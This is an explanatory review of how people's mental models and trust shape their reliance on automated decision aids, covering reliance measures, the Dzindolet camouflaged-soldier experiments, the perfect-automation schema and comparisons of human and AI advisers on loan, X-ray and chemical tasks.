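# How people's mental models of automated decision aids shape their reliance on them

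## Decision aids, mental models and how reliance is measured

An automated decision aid is a system that gives a person information, a prediction or a recommendation but leaves the final decision to them. A navigation app, for example, shows a route and an arrival time, and the driver decides whether to take that route. Judges also use a decision aid when they consult a risk score before setting bail, as do people who ask a chatbot whether a rash needs a doctor. The quality of the decision depends on how good the advice is and on whether the person follows it at the right times.

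People's beliefs about a decision aid affect when they follow it. A driver who thinks a navigation app has live traffic data will accept an odd detour at rush hour, while one who thinks it uses an old map will ignore the same detour. Neither driver has seen the software, so both act on a rough idea of what it does and when it goes wrong. Psychologists call such a set of working beliefs a mental model.

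### Mental models and schemas

The term "mental model" is older than the study of decision aids. *Reasoning about possibilities*, a paper on the psychology of reasoning, traces the idea to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed that the mind builds "small-scale models" of reality and runs them faster than real time, so that the results can guide action. Craik's example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of shafts and gears that forecast the tides although nothing in it looked like the earth, the moon or the sea. More than 25 years later, Philip Johnson-Laird and others used a similar idea to explain how people understand speech and text. They proposed that a listener builds a model of the situation described, and that the model's structure matches the situation's as far as possible. Someone who hears that a cup is left of a plate and the plate is left of a spoon can then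 infer from the model that the cup is left of the spoon.

Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist who wrote about design, applied the term to the devices people use. In a 1983 chapter, *Some Observations on Mental Models*, he wrote that people form models of a system by interacting with it and keep changing them until they get a workable result. The models need not be technically accurate, and usually aren't. They are also incomplete, and unstable because people forget details. People have little ability to "run" them in their heads to predict what a device will do. The Interaction Design Foundation's *Mental models* recounts that Norman distinguished mental models from conceptual models, which are devised as tools for teaching or understanding a physical system. For example, a navigation app's help page offers a conceptual model, while a driver's beliefs about the app after a month of use are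 a mental model.

In research on decision aids, a mental model is a person's working beliefs about what a system does, how it works and when it fails. Norman noted that earlier experience with similar systems constrains these models. A related concept is the schema, a general belief that a person brings to a new system before using it, such as the belief that computers do not make mistakes in arithmetic. One much-studied example is the perfect-automation schema, the belief that automation works almost flawlessly. A driver who uses a bad navigation app for a week may change their mental model of that app but keep the same schema about machines in general.

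### Trust, perceived reliability and reliance

In everyday speech, "trust" can mean a feeling about a machine, an opinion of its accuracy, or the act of using it. Researchers need a separate term for each, because one can increase while another decreases.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review on which much later work builds, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire, with items such as "I think I can trust the AI" on a seven-point scale. Perceived reliability is a person's estimate of how often the aid is right, which may differ from how often it is actually right. Reliance is a behaviour, the extent to which a person's decisions follow the aid.

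Lee and See arrange these in a sequence taken from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein. Beliefs about the system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention to use the system or not, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Other writers place trust elsewhere in the sequence. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's widely cited definition makes trust a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is closer to an intention, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) still describes trust this way. Lee and See object that defining trust as an intention or an act makes it impossible to separate its effect from the effects of workload or self-confidence, which is a good reason to keep the narrower meaning of trust as an attitude.

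The sequence can break at several points. An operator may trust a system and intend to use it but lack the time to switch it on, or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. Self-confidence also matters. A driver who thinks an app is right 90% of the time, but that their own judgement is right 95% of the time, will overrule the app. When the stakes are high, people may rely on a system they consider unreliable. Someone who believes that nine out of ten fire alarms are false still leaves the building. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the case of a customer who does not trust a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier models to list the beliefs that drive the choice: how likely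 the system is to be correct, how likely the user is to be correct unaided, and what the user would gain or lose from each outcome. Trust questionnaires do not measure these beliefs directly, so a rise in trust scores is weak evidence that people's behaviour has changed.

Lee and See describe how well a person's trust fits the automation in three ways. Calibration is the match between trust and what the automation can do. Trust that exceeds capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short is distrust. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. If an app improves greatly and a driver's trust barely changes, resolution is poor. Specificity is how far trust attaches to particular parts or functions, as when a driver trusts the app's distances but not its arrival times. They argue that trust matters most when a system is too complex for anyone to understand completely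 and no procedure covers the situation, because trust then guides reliance where the person's mental model is not enough.

Lee and See describe the behaviour that results from poor fit with two older terms from Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, misuse and disuse. Misuse is relying on automation when one should not. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped, as some paper-mill operators did with automated controllers. Newer work uses the terms over-reliance, which means following an aid when one's own judgement or other evidence would have served better, and under-reliance, which means rejecting an aid when following it would have served better. How researchers classify a case depends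 largely on how they interpret "would have served better" and on what they can measure.

### Measuring reliance

The simplest measure is the share of cases in which a person's final decision matches the aid's output. Because that figure alone cannot distinguish good acceptance from bad, researchers usually split it by whether the advice was right:

Acceptance of correct advice = correct outputs accepted ÷ all correct outputs

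Acceptance of wrong advice = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs

Many studies report acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance and rejection of correct advice as under-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues point out that the acceptance rate includes people who already agreed with the advice as well as people who were influenced by it. For example, a driver who already meant to take the motorway has not relied on an app that then recommends it.

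Their remedy comes from research on human advice, in which a "judge" makes the decision and an "adviser" only advises. The person answers alone, sees the advice, and answers again. Researchers can then look only at the cases in which the advice contradicted the first answer:

Switching rate = answers changed to match the advice ÷ first answers that differed from the advice

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define the level of reliance in the same way, as the probability that the decision-maker goes with the AI given that the AI and the human recommend different things. Where the two agree, they hold, the level of reliance is undefined. Schemmer and colleagues divide the disagreements further, by who was right:

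Relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after correct advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met correct advice

Relative self-reliance = right first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a person who could always tell good advice from bad would score 1 on each. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance and found no agreed way to measure it. Ten studies used the older method of separating responses to correct advice from responses to wrong advice, and ten used the pair of measures from Schemmer and colleagues. In 20 of the 22, people answered before they saw the advice in at least part of the study. That design isolates the influence of the advice, but it is less realistic because it makes people think a case through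 first, while many aids in daily use show their output from the start.

Where the answer is a number, a switch is too crude a unit, because people can move part of the way. Researchers then use the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a driver expects a trip to take 40 minutes, the app shows 60, and the driver settles on 45. The weight is (45 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40) = 0.25. A weight of 0 means the driver ignored the app, 0.5 means the driver averaged the two estimates, and 1 means the driver adopted the app's figure. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate. It falls below 0 if the driver moves away from the advice and rises above 1 if the driver moves past it.

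Whether a weight of 0.25 is too low depends on how accurate the driver and the app are. If their errors are independent and neither is biased, the weight that minimises the expected squared error is s² ÷ (s² + a²), where s is the standard deviation of the driver's errors and a is the standard deviation of the app's. If s is 10 minutes and a is 5, the best weight is 100 ÷ 125, or 0.8, and the driver should have settled on 56 minutes. The weight of advice measures only how far somebody moved, so judging whether they moved too little or too much requires a standard for what they should have done. Judging reliance in yes-or-no decisions requires one too.

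### Why accepting wrong advice can be the best policy

Suppose an aid is right in 90 of 100 cases, and a person working alone is right in 70 but cannot tell which of the aid's outputs are wrong. Always following the aid gives 90 correct decisions, and never following it gives 70. Following it in a random subset of cases gives a number in between, because every 10 cases the person decides alone produce 2 fewer correct decisions on average. The person therefore does best by always following the aid, even though this means accepting all 10 wrong outputs. By the usual measure, this is an over-reliance rate of 100%, the worst possible score. Schemmer and colleagues state the general rule that if an aid's errors are random and nobody can detect them, one should always follow whichever party is right more often.

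For example, if the aid is an app that picks the faster of two routes, the person is a driver, and their errors are independent, 100 trips divide on average as follows.

| | Driver's first choice right | Driver's first choice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| App right | 63 | 27 |
| App wrong | 7 | 3 |

With only two routes, driver and app disagree on 34 trips (27 + 7), and the app is right on 27 of them. A driver who always follows the app has a relative AI reliance of 27 out of 27 and a relative self-reliance of 0 out of 7. This is the best available policy, yet it scores 0 on one of two measures whose ideal value is 1. Schemmer and colleagues accept that random errors make their ideal unattainable, and they designed the pair of measures for tasks in which some errors follow a pattern.

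Now suppose the driver, having heard that the app is right nine times in ten, follows it in nine out of ten disagreements, chosen at random. The driver gets 88 trips right. Of the 12 mistakes, about nine come from accepting wrong advice and about three from rejecting correct advice. A researcher who sorts mistakes by outcome would conclude that the driver over-relies on the app, yet the driver would do better by following it more. Guo and colleagues find this contradiction in published work, where teams of people and AI do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people follow it too little, even though most of the teams' mistakes are counted as following it too much.

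### Judging the outcome or judging the policy

Researchers define over-reliance either by how each decision turned out or by how a person's behaviour compares with the best policy available at the time.

Outcome-based definitions are easy to apply, but they can classify the same behaviour differently. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, note that no acceptance rate counts as the norm, and they list three tests for excessive acceptance: whether it exceeds the system's accuracy, whether it is higher for wrong suggestions than for correct ones, and whether it is higher for wrong suggestions where the user would have been right alone than for correct suggestions where the user would have been wrong. The driver who always follows the app fails the first test, because the app is only 90% accurate, but passes the other two.

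Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, raise the more basic objection that outcome-based grading depends on luck. Two loan applications may have identical recorded details and receive the same AI advice, yet one borrower repays and the other defaults. Under the outcome-based definition, following the advice is then appropriate for one application and inappropriate for the other, though nobody could have told them apart. They also imagine a person who is right 60% of the time using an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person follows the AI when it errs, the definition counts this as over-reliance. Fok and Weld propose grading the strategy instead, so that reliance is appropriate when a person follows the AI where it can be expected to do better than the person, and not elsewhere.

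What users can expect from an aid in a given case depends on what they know. If they know only its past accuracy, they can only choose to follow it always or never. Knowing the details of the case lets them be more selective. Fok and Weld give the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which is usually accurate but errs in unusual scenes such as snowy landscapes, so experienced photographers override it there. The aid's output can also be informative. A user who knows that an aid rarely raises false alarms can accept its alarms and check only the cases where it reports no problem.

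Guo and colleagues quantify this idea by imagining a rational decision-maker who sees the case, the human's first answer and the AI's answer, knows how often each answer is right in such circumstances, and picks the one more likely to be right. That decision-maker's expected score is the benchmark. The baseline is the score from always following whichever of the human or the AI does better overall. The gap between the two scores is the most that a person's case-by-case judgement could add.

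In the example of the driver and the app, suppose that all 10 of the app's errors fall on the 20 trips that coincide with a football match. The app is then right on half of those trips and on all of the other 80, while the driver is right 70% of the time on both kinds of trip. A driver who knows this follows the app on the 80 ordinary trips and ignores it on the 20 match-day trips, making 80 + 14 = 94 correct choices. The baseline is 90, so the gap is 4. Under this policy, which is the best one, the driver follows the app in 24 of the 34 disagreements, a reliance level of about 71%.

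Two drivers can fall short of that for different reasons. Anna always follows the app and gets 90. Her reliance level of 100% is too high and loses her 4 correct choices, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. Ben sides with the app in 24 disagreements, which is the right level of reliance, but these include all 10 on match days and only 14 of the 24 on ordinary days. He gets 80, fewer than the app alone. His shortfall of 14 is discrimination loss, which comes from failing to distinguish the cases in which the app is better from those in which the driver is. (Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap of 4, which gives 1 for Anna and 3.5 for Ben.) Advice to trust the app less might help Anna a little, if she happened to apply it on match days. It would not help Ben, because he needs to know about the football matches.

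Comparison with a best policy is the fairer standard, but a demanding one. The rational decision-maker knows the app's record on match days, so a newcomer to the town can fall short of the benchmark through missing information rather than bad judgement. The benchmark is also hard to estimate when every case is different, because a policy fitted to the recorded outcomes will appear to perform better than any real policy could. Guo and colleagues therefore compute an upper and a lower bound for it.

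Outcomes still have some value as evidence. When a driver follows the app past a "road closed" sign, the information needed to catch the error is in plain view, so the decision is a mistake by either standard. Researchers use situations like this to study automation bias, in which people use an aid's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence themselves. When a study reports that people accepted wrong advice, readers need to know what other information those people had.

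### Three claims about users' beliefs

Three claims about mental models run through the research on decision aids, and each implies a different pattern in these measures.

One hypothesis is that people expect machines to be perfect and abandon them after seeing them make a mistake. If so, a visible mistake should make people less likely to accept the aid's advice, whether correct or wrong, and by more than its true error rate warrants. The same mistake by a human adviser should reduce acceptance less.

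Telling users that they can reject an output could also change what they do. A driver who thought a navigation app's route was an instruction might override it more often after learning that it is only a suggestion. But more overrides do not necessarily lead to better decisions. If the aid is right 90% of the time and the person 70%, extra overrides made at random will make the decisions worse.

The last claim is that people can learn where an aid fails. The evidence would be a change in which outputs people accept, though the overall acceptance rate may hardly change. For example, a driver who has always followed the app might start to ignore it on match days and go from 90 correct choices to 94.

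## Searching for a camouflaged soldier with an imperfect aid

The claim that people expect machines to be perfect and abandon them after a mistake comes from experiments that Mary Dzindolet, Linda Pierce, Hall Beck and their colleagues ran around 2000. Students at Cameron University in Oklahoma searched photographs of Fort Sill, a nearby army post, for a camouflaged soldier, with advice from a computer program that sometimes made mistakes.

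*Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (Dzindolet, 2001) concerns two devices intended to stop soldiers from firing on their own side. A gunner sends a microwave or laser signal towards a possible target, and a reply identifies the target as a friend. The gunner may still shoot a friend by ignoring the device, or by relying on it completely when the friend's equipment fails to reply.

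### The detection task

Participants saw about 200 slides, each for about three-quarters of a second. About half the slides contained one soldier, who was sometimes easy to find and sometimes hard. The rest showed only terrain. As Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) report in *A Framework of Automation Use*, the experimenters told participants that a routine called the contrast detector scanned each photograph for contrasts that suggested a human being. If the routine detected a probable soldier, the screen showed "present" and a red circle. Otherwise it showed "absent" and a green circle. Participants could take as long as they liked to decide whether the slide contained a soldier, and they rated their confidence on a five-point scale. The experimenters described missing a soldier and reporting one who was not there as equally serious errors.

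Participants seemed to rely too much on the detector in experiments where they saw its output before answering, and too little in experiments where they saw it only afterwards.

### Advice before the answer

In the study of combat identification, 91 students viewed 226 slides. Some worked alone. The others had a detector that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time, and the experimenters told them how accurate it was. These students' error rate was .13 on slides where the detector was right and .27 on slides where it was wrong. The researchers called the first rate disuse, or under-reliance, and the second misuse, or over-reliance. They concluded that misuse was more common than disuse at every level of accuracy.

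The researchers derived these rates from participants' answers and confidence ratings using signal detection theory, a method for analysing decisions based on uncertain evidence, rather than by simply counting wrong answers. A rate of .27 means that, given one slide with a soldier and one without, both drawn from those the detector got wrong, participants would rate the empty slide as likelier to contain a soldier about 27% of the time. This measure has the advantage of not penalising someone for a general tendency to answer "present".

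The conclusion about misuse is harder to defend. Dzindolet and colleagues define misuse as relying on an aid when a rational decision-maker would do better to ignore it. Whether participants did this depends on their policy for using the detector across all the slides, but the .27 is their error rate on only the slides it got wrong. If those slides were as hard as the ones it got right, a participant who ignored the detector would have about the same error rate on both sets. Once the detector has any influence, errors become rarer on the slides it gets right and more common on those it gets wrong. The gap between .13 and .27 is therefore evidence that the detector influenced participants, but not that they relied on it too much.

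The best policy for this task shows how large the gap should be. Half the slides contain a soldier, so a "present" response from a 90% accurate detector makes the odds 9 to 1 that a soldier is there. A participant should then answer "absent" only if their own glimpse of the slide favours an empty scene by more than 9 to 1. This threshold falls to 3 to 1 with a 75% accurate detector and 1.5 to 1 with a 60% accurate detector.

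Suppose a participant is right on 80% of slides when working alone, and makes errors independently of the detector's. If the strength of the visual evidence follows the bell curves that signal detection theory usually assumes, the best policy gives these results:

| Detector's accuracy | Participant's errors when the detector is right | Participant's errors when the detector is wrong | Correct answers overall |
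|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 14% | 27% | 81% |
| 75% | 7% | 43% | 84% |
| 90% | 2% | 68% | 92% |

Even someone who used the 90% accurate detector perfectly would go along with two-thirds of its mistakes, which the researchers' criterion would count as serious misuse. The rates the researchers observed, .13 and .27, look most like those in the row for the 60% accurate detector. They match only loosely, because the 80% is an assumption and the published rates come from confidence ratings, but such rates could come from someone who used a poor aid perfectly or a good aid too little.

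More seriously, participants did not rely more on the more reliable detectors, which in Lee and See's terms is poor resolution. Under the best policy, they would accept about a quarter of the detector's mistakes when it is 60% accurate and two-thirds when it is 90% accurate. If their reliance hardly changed, at least one group must have been far from the best policy, most likely the group with the 90% accurate detector, which probably relied on it too little. Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that one reason is that participants learned the detector's accuracy only at the start, and that feedback after every slide might have made them take more account of it.

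Other research on detection tasks also suggests that people use good advice too little. According to *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022), earlier studies indicated that people require less evidence for an answer when the aid gives it, but adjust by less than they should. Bartlett and McCarley likewise note in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* that people with an aid often perform worse than they would by combining its judgement with their own in the statistically ideal way. Their experiments used aids that were 93% reliable.

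### Advice after the answer

In experiments from 1999, participants gave their answer and rated their confidence before they saw the detector's result. After all 200 slides, the experimenters told some participants how many errors they and the detector had made. Each participant could then earn $0.50 in cafeteria coupons for every correct decision on ten randomly chosen slides. They chose whether their own decisions or the detector's would count, and explained the choice in writing.

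Most participants chose their own decisions, including 81% of those who had learned that the detector was far better than they were. In a similar experiment by Moes and colleagues, 67% of participants chose to ignore the aid's decisions even though it had made half as many errors as they had over 200 trials.

This is firmer evidence of under-reliance than the .27 is of over-reliance. Participants did not know which ten slides the experimenters would draw, so they could not pick out the ones on which they had done better than the detector. Anyone who believed the feedback and wanted as many coupons as possible should have chosen the detector. But choosing their own performance cost them little. A participant who was right on 80% of slides could expect to earn $4.00, compared with $4.50 from a detector that was right on 90%, and someone might give up 50 cents for the satisfaction of being paid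 for their own work.

Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the difference between the two sets of experiments to automation bias. The aid's output can replace a careful look at the picture only if people see it before they answer. When they see it afterwards, they show a preference for their own judgement. Dzindolet and colleagues support this with a study of flight planning, in which many pilots who received a poor route from an automated aid explored fewer alternatives than pilots who received none.

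The researchers call their comparison indirect evidence, and it is weak because the procedures differed in more than the timing of the advice. In the first, participants answered slide by slide and could follow the detector on some slides and not others. In the second, they made a single choice between two complete records, sometimes after seeing both scores. The researchers also measured over-reliance in the first procedure with a criterion that almost any use of the aid would meet. A fair test would change only the timing and compare both groups with the same best policy. As it stands, participants may have underused a good detector in both procedures.

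### Why people preferred their own answers

In the 2001 framework, people decide whether to use an aid by comparing how reliable they think it is with how reliable they think they are. Dzindolet and colleagues call the result the aid's perceived utility. Both estimates can be wrong. People tend to overestimate their own abilities, which leads to under-reliance, and to expect a great deal of machines, which leads to over-reliance. The researchers call this second tendency a "bias toward automation". It is a belief about how well machines perform, whereas automation bias is a way of using advice, which the researchers expect people to apply to advice from humans too.

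The comparison explains why a better aid may not get more use. On this account, someone who believes they are right 80% of the time has no reason to care whether the aid is right 60% or 75% of the time. But it does not easily explain why reliance was so similar at aid accuracies of 60%, 75% and 90%, because participants would have had to place their own accuracy above or below that whole range. The comparison is also a poor guide to what people should do when they can decide case by case. In the table above, a person who is right 80% of the time gains about four percentage points from a detector that is right only 75% of the time, because it adds information on slides where their own glimpse was unclear.

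Some of the written explanations fit the idea that people compare the detector with themselves. In one experiment, 23% of participants wrote that they trusted the detector less than they trusted themselves. Others gave reasons that had little to do with accuracy. Of the students who were told that they and the detector had made about the same number of errors, 71% wrote that relying on the detector would not earn them more. This explains why they were indifferent, but not why they then chose to rely on their own answers. Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that relying on themselves gave the students a sense of control.

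Other participants thought they ought to rely on themselves. One student wrote that being paid for their own performance "seems more 'fair' to me". Twenty-four participants with a human adviser gave this reason (44%), compared with nine who had an automated one (17%). Feedback may do little to change these participants' minds, because they have not misjudged the detector. Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2007), in *Automation usage decisions*, later treated errors of appraisal and errors of intent as separate problems in a target-detection task.

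The rest of the framework concerns effort. Dzindolet and colleagues treat a person and an aid as a small team, and borrow from research on why people work less hard in groups. In James Shepperd's theory, effort depends on whether people think their contribution is necessary, whether they expect the group's success to bring a reward, and whether the reward is worth the work. In one experiment on the first factor, people in groups of nine thought of fewer uses for a knife than people working alone. They did not slack when the object was a detached doorknob, a harder problem that made each person's ideas seem more necessary. By analogy, a person who thinks an aid is much better than they are may stop trying.

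Tiredness, boredom and other duties make checking an aid's work more of an effort. The best evidence that Dzindolet and colleagues cite is a flight-simulation study by Parasuraman and others, in which people over-relied on an automated monitoring system when they also had two manual tasks, but not when monitoring was their only task. Switching between manual and automatic operation also takes effort, so a person who starts with the aid may stay with it too long, and one who starts by hand may never turn it on.

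The framework is less clear about high stakes. Dzindolet and colleagues argue that large rewards or penalties make people work hard and decide for themselves, so under-reliance may be the main problem in combat. They mention interviews in which Gulf War soldiers said they had turned off their automated systems. Yet they predict that larger rewards or penalties would have reduced under-reliance in their own experiments. Both could be true if higher stakes have one effect on how hard people look at a slide and another on how carefully they choose between two scores, but none of these experiments varied the stakes.

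### The perfect-automation schema

The framework left a puzzle because if people expect machines to perform very well, they should be keen to use them, but the participants who chose between their own record and the detector's were not.

The expectation itself has good support. In one experiment, the researchers told half the participants that they would see the contrast detector's decisions, and the other half that they would see the previous participant's. They warned both groups that the adviser was imperfect. Participants then estimated how many errors it would make on the next 200 slides. On average, they expected 14.19 errors from the detector and 46.17 from the human, or accuracy of about 93% and 77%. However, the researchers acknowledge earlier reports that people tend to start with low expectations of automation.

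Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002), in *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task*, compared human and automated advisers directly. Nearly 275 students each took part in one of three experiments. They generally preferred to rely on themselves. Their self-reports favoured the automated adviser, but they were more likely to under-rely on it than on the human one. A general preference for one's own judgement cannot explain this difference. Nor can the sense of obligation in the earlier written explanations, which was more common with human advisers and so should have produced the opposite result.

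To account for it, the researchers proposed that people have a "perfect automation" schema. Their argument has four steps:

1. People expect a machine to be nearly perfect.
2. When it errs, the error violates this expectation, so people notice and remember it.
3. Their trust then falls below the level that the machine's record warrants.
4. They rely on themselves instead.

People expect other humans to make mistakes, so a human adviser's errors are less striking and do less damage.

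High expectations alone would not produce this result. Suppose both advisers make 20 errors on 200 slides. That is worse than the 14 expected of the detector and much better than the 46 expected of the human, so a participant might well feel disappointed with the detector and pleased with the human. But if the participant gave the expectation and the record equal weight, they would predict 17 errors from the detector and 33 from the human on the next 200 slides, and would still prefer the detector. To prefer the human, they must give the detector's errors extra weight, which the second and third steps are meant to explain.

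The second step also has the least direct support, because the researchers assumed the schema to explain the gap between what people reported and what they did. Researchers could test it more directly by asking people how many errors they remembered each adviser making and checking whether they overcounted the machine's. In line with this step, some related studies find that people come to ignore alarms that have sounded falsely before (the "cry wolf" effect), and that publicising an alarm's trustworthiness reduces this effect. But ignoring a bad alarm could also be reasonable, and it does not show that people judge machines more harshly than humans.

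All-or-none thinking, the belief that a machine either works or is broken, could lead people to give errors extra weight. To someone who thinks this way, a single mistake may be a sign of a fault that will cause more. The participants' estimates do not suggest that they thought this way about the detector. Someone who predicts 14 errors in 200 slides expects a working machine to make some mistakes, and should not be shocked by the first one. But averages can hide differences, and some participants may have expected no errors. The 2002 experiments could not settle this with a questionnaire because, as *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* points out, no measure of the schema existed until that later paper developed one.

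Evidence on the last step, from lower trust to self-reliance, is mixed. In experiments by John Lee and Neville Moray, people ran a simulated orange-juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days. They could operate each of three subsystems by hand or automatically and switch easily between the two. Although one subsystem failed from time to time, people rarely changed their allocation during a session. Some simply preferred automatic control and others preferred manual. Running a plant differs from judging photographs, but the result shows that a visible failure does not always make people stop using a machine.

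In a later experiment with the soldier slides, Dzindolet, Beck and Pierce found that people were less likely to reject the detector when told about its superior performance, either after each slide or at the end. Feedback after each slide reveals the detector's errors, which on a simple reading of the schema should have increased rejection, but it also reveals the participants' own, more frequent errors. People who see only the machine's mistakes may abandon it because they have nothing to compare them with. Their reaction to an error may therefore depend as much on what they know about their own accuracy as on what they believe about machines.

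### Telling people why the aid errs

In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) examined trust more closely in three studies with the same kind of slides. Participants first considered the detector trustworthy and reliable, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable detectors. This is the best evidence from these experiments for the third step of the argument, that trust falls below what the detector's record warrants. It relies on participants' own reports, and the researchers called for better questionnaires.

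Participants did not lose trust in the detector when the researchers explained why it might err. They trusted it more and relied on it more than participants who had no explanation. This fits the schema. To someone who thinks that machines either work or are broken, an unexplained error suggests a breakdown. If the same person knows that the detector looks for contrasts, they can guess that a shadow with a human outline might mislead it and that the next slide may be easy for it.

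But the explanation increased trust and reliance even where the detector did not warrant them. People cannot work out how often an aid errs from knowing why it errs. The same explanation applies to a detector that mistakes shadows for soldiers on one slide in twenty and to one that does so on eight in twenty, so a user who finds it reassuring will rely more on either. This corrects under-reliance on the better detector but may cause over-reliance on the worse one.

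An explanation could be more useful if it helped people recognise the slides the detector was likely to get wrong. They could then distrust a "present" response when they had seen a suspicious shadow and accept it otherwise. Their reliance would become more selective without necessarily increasing overall. That would have been difficult here because each slide was visible for less than a second and was gone by the time people had to decide whether to believe the detector.

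## Human and machine advisers compared on loans, X-rays and chemicals

The perfect-automation schema may explain why students distrusted the soldier detector after seeing it err. If so, people who hold the schema strongly should lose more trust after an error than people who hold it weakly. People should also lose more trust in a machine than in a human adviser after an error. Later researchers wrote questionnaires to identify people who hold the schema, and ran experiments in which they attributed the same advice to a person or a machine.

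### Measuring the schema

A questionnaire that Stephanie Merritt and colleagues published in *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* (2015) measures high expectations and all-or-none thinking separately. People rate from 1 to 5 how much they agree with statements such as "Automated systems can always be counted on to make accurate decisions" (high expectations) and "If an automated system makes an error, then it is broken" (all-or-none thinking). Both sample statements appear in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019).

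In the two 2015 studies, participants answered the questionnaire, worked with imperfect aids and reported their trust. Those who scored higher on all-or-none thinking lost more trust after the aids made errors, while high expectations were not significantly related to the loss. The two scores were only weakly correlated, at .05 in one sample and .38 in the other. The researchers suggested treating them as separate beliefs, with all-or-none thinking as the better measure of the schema.

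An invented example shows why the two beliefs could have different effects. Clara and David both expect a new aid to be right 95% of the time. Clara holds her estimate as if she had already seen the aid get 19 cases right and one wrong, so a new error lowers it to 19 out of 21, or about 90%. David thinks there is a 90% chance that the aid is perfect and a 10% chance that it is faulty and right only half the time, which also averages 95%. A perfect aid makes no errors, so after one error David is certain that the aid is faulty, and his estimate falls to 50%.

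The size of Clara's fall depends more on how firmly she holds her expectation than on how high it is. With the same weight of 20 cases, someone who expected 80% would drop about 4 points, to 76%, which is not much less than Clara's drop. If Clara's expectation had the weight of only two cases, a single error would take her from 95% to 63%. With her original weight of 20 cases, ten correct outputs after the error bring her back to about 94%, but David stays at 50% unless he thinks someone has repaired the aid.

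Before the error, nobody could tell Clara and David apart by asking how reliable they thought the aid was. This may explain why three other studies seem to contradict Merritt's. Two used a simulator of human-robot interaction, and one surveyed F-16 pilots about a system that takes over the controls when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. In all three, people with high expectations trusted the machine more, and all-or-none thinking had no such relationship with trust. But how much someone trusts a machine is a different question from how much trust they lose when it errs. High expectations could affect the starting level and all-or-none thinking the fall. (The pilots' system is also not a decision aid in the usual sense, because it acts by itself.)

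The questionnaire itself has problems. When Merritt and colleagues gave it to 475 online respondents in 2019, scores for the two beliefs had a correlation of .60, much higher than before. Respondents' answers to statements about the same belief were also too inconsistent for the researchers to consider either score reliable. Gibson, Capiola and colleagues published a revised version in 2023 to fix this. Its scores were more consistent, but they were only about as good as the old ones at predicting how trustworthy people found a system, whether they intended to rely on it and whether they endorsed its use. None of these outcomes measures the fall in trust after an error.

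The 2019 averages also give some reason to doubt that the schema is common. The mean score was 2.65 for high expectations and 2.70 for all-or-none thinking, both slightly below the midpoint of 3, toward "disagree". The same people averaged 3.92 on a scale of general willingness to trust machines, so most of them apparently trusted machines without believing that machines were always right. The statements are extreme, and someone who disagrees that machines are "always" right may still expect too much of them. But if few people think like David, the schema cannot explain a fall in trust across a whole sample.

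### The same advice from a colleague, an AI or a decision support system

*Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* (Rieger, Roesler and Manzey, 2022) reports three online experiments, run between November 2020 and April 2021, on whether people forgive humans more readily than machines. Participants made ten decisions, each with a recommendation from an adviser. The researchers told each participant that the adviser was an experienced colleague, an innovative AI using deep neural networks, or a well-established decision support system with a fixed algorithm. They told all participants that their adviser was more than 90% reliable.

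The experiments differed in the task:

- **Loans.** Participants decided how much to lend to fictional applicants, using details such as their job, debts and securities. The final sample was 281 people.
- **X-rays.** Participants estimated what percentage of a simulated scan was brighter than a set shade of grey and so might be malignant. The sample was 268.
- **Chemicals.** Participants estimated what percentage of an image was orange, which stood for reactive particles in a container. The sample was 274.

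Half the participants received only correct recommendations, while the other half received an obviously wrong one on the seventh decision. In the loan task, the adviser recommended lending the full amount to someone with no job and large debts. In the other two tasks, it put the percentage at 8% when it was 59%. After the tenth decision, participants rated their trust in the adviser from 0 to 100 and estimated its reliability. They also rated, from 1 to 7, whether the adviser took responsibility for its actions and whether they would want to be judged by such an adviser alone.

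| Task | Adviser | Trust | Takes responsibility | Willingness to be judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | Colleague | 84.7 | 5.08 | 2.79 |
| Loans | AI | 76.4 | 3.66 | 3.68 |
| Loans | Decision support system | 78.3 | 3.40 | 3.93 |
| X-rays | Colleague | 82.6 | 5.07 | 2.19 |
| X-rays | AI | 65.7 | 2.68 | 2.35 |
| X-rays | Decision support system | 69.6 | 2.99 | 3.10 |
| Chemicals | Colleague | 78.8 | 4.42 | 2.35 |
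| Chemicals | AI | 66.8 | 2.81 | 3.30 |
| Chemicals | Decision support system | 67.1 | 2.80 | 3.03 |

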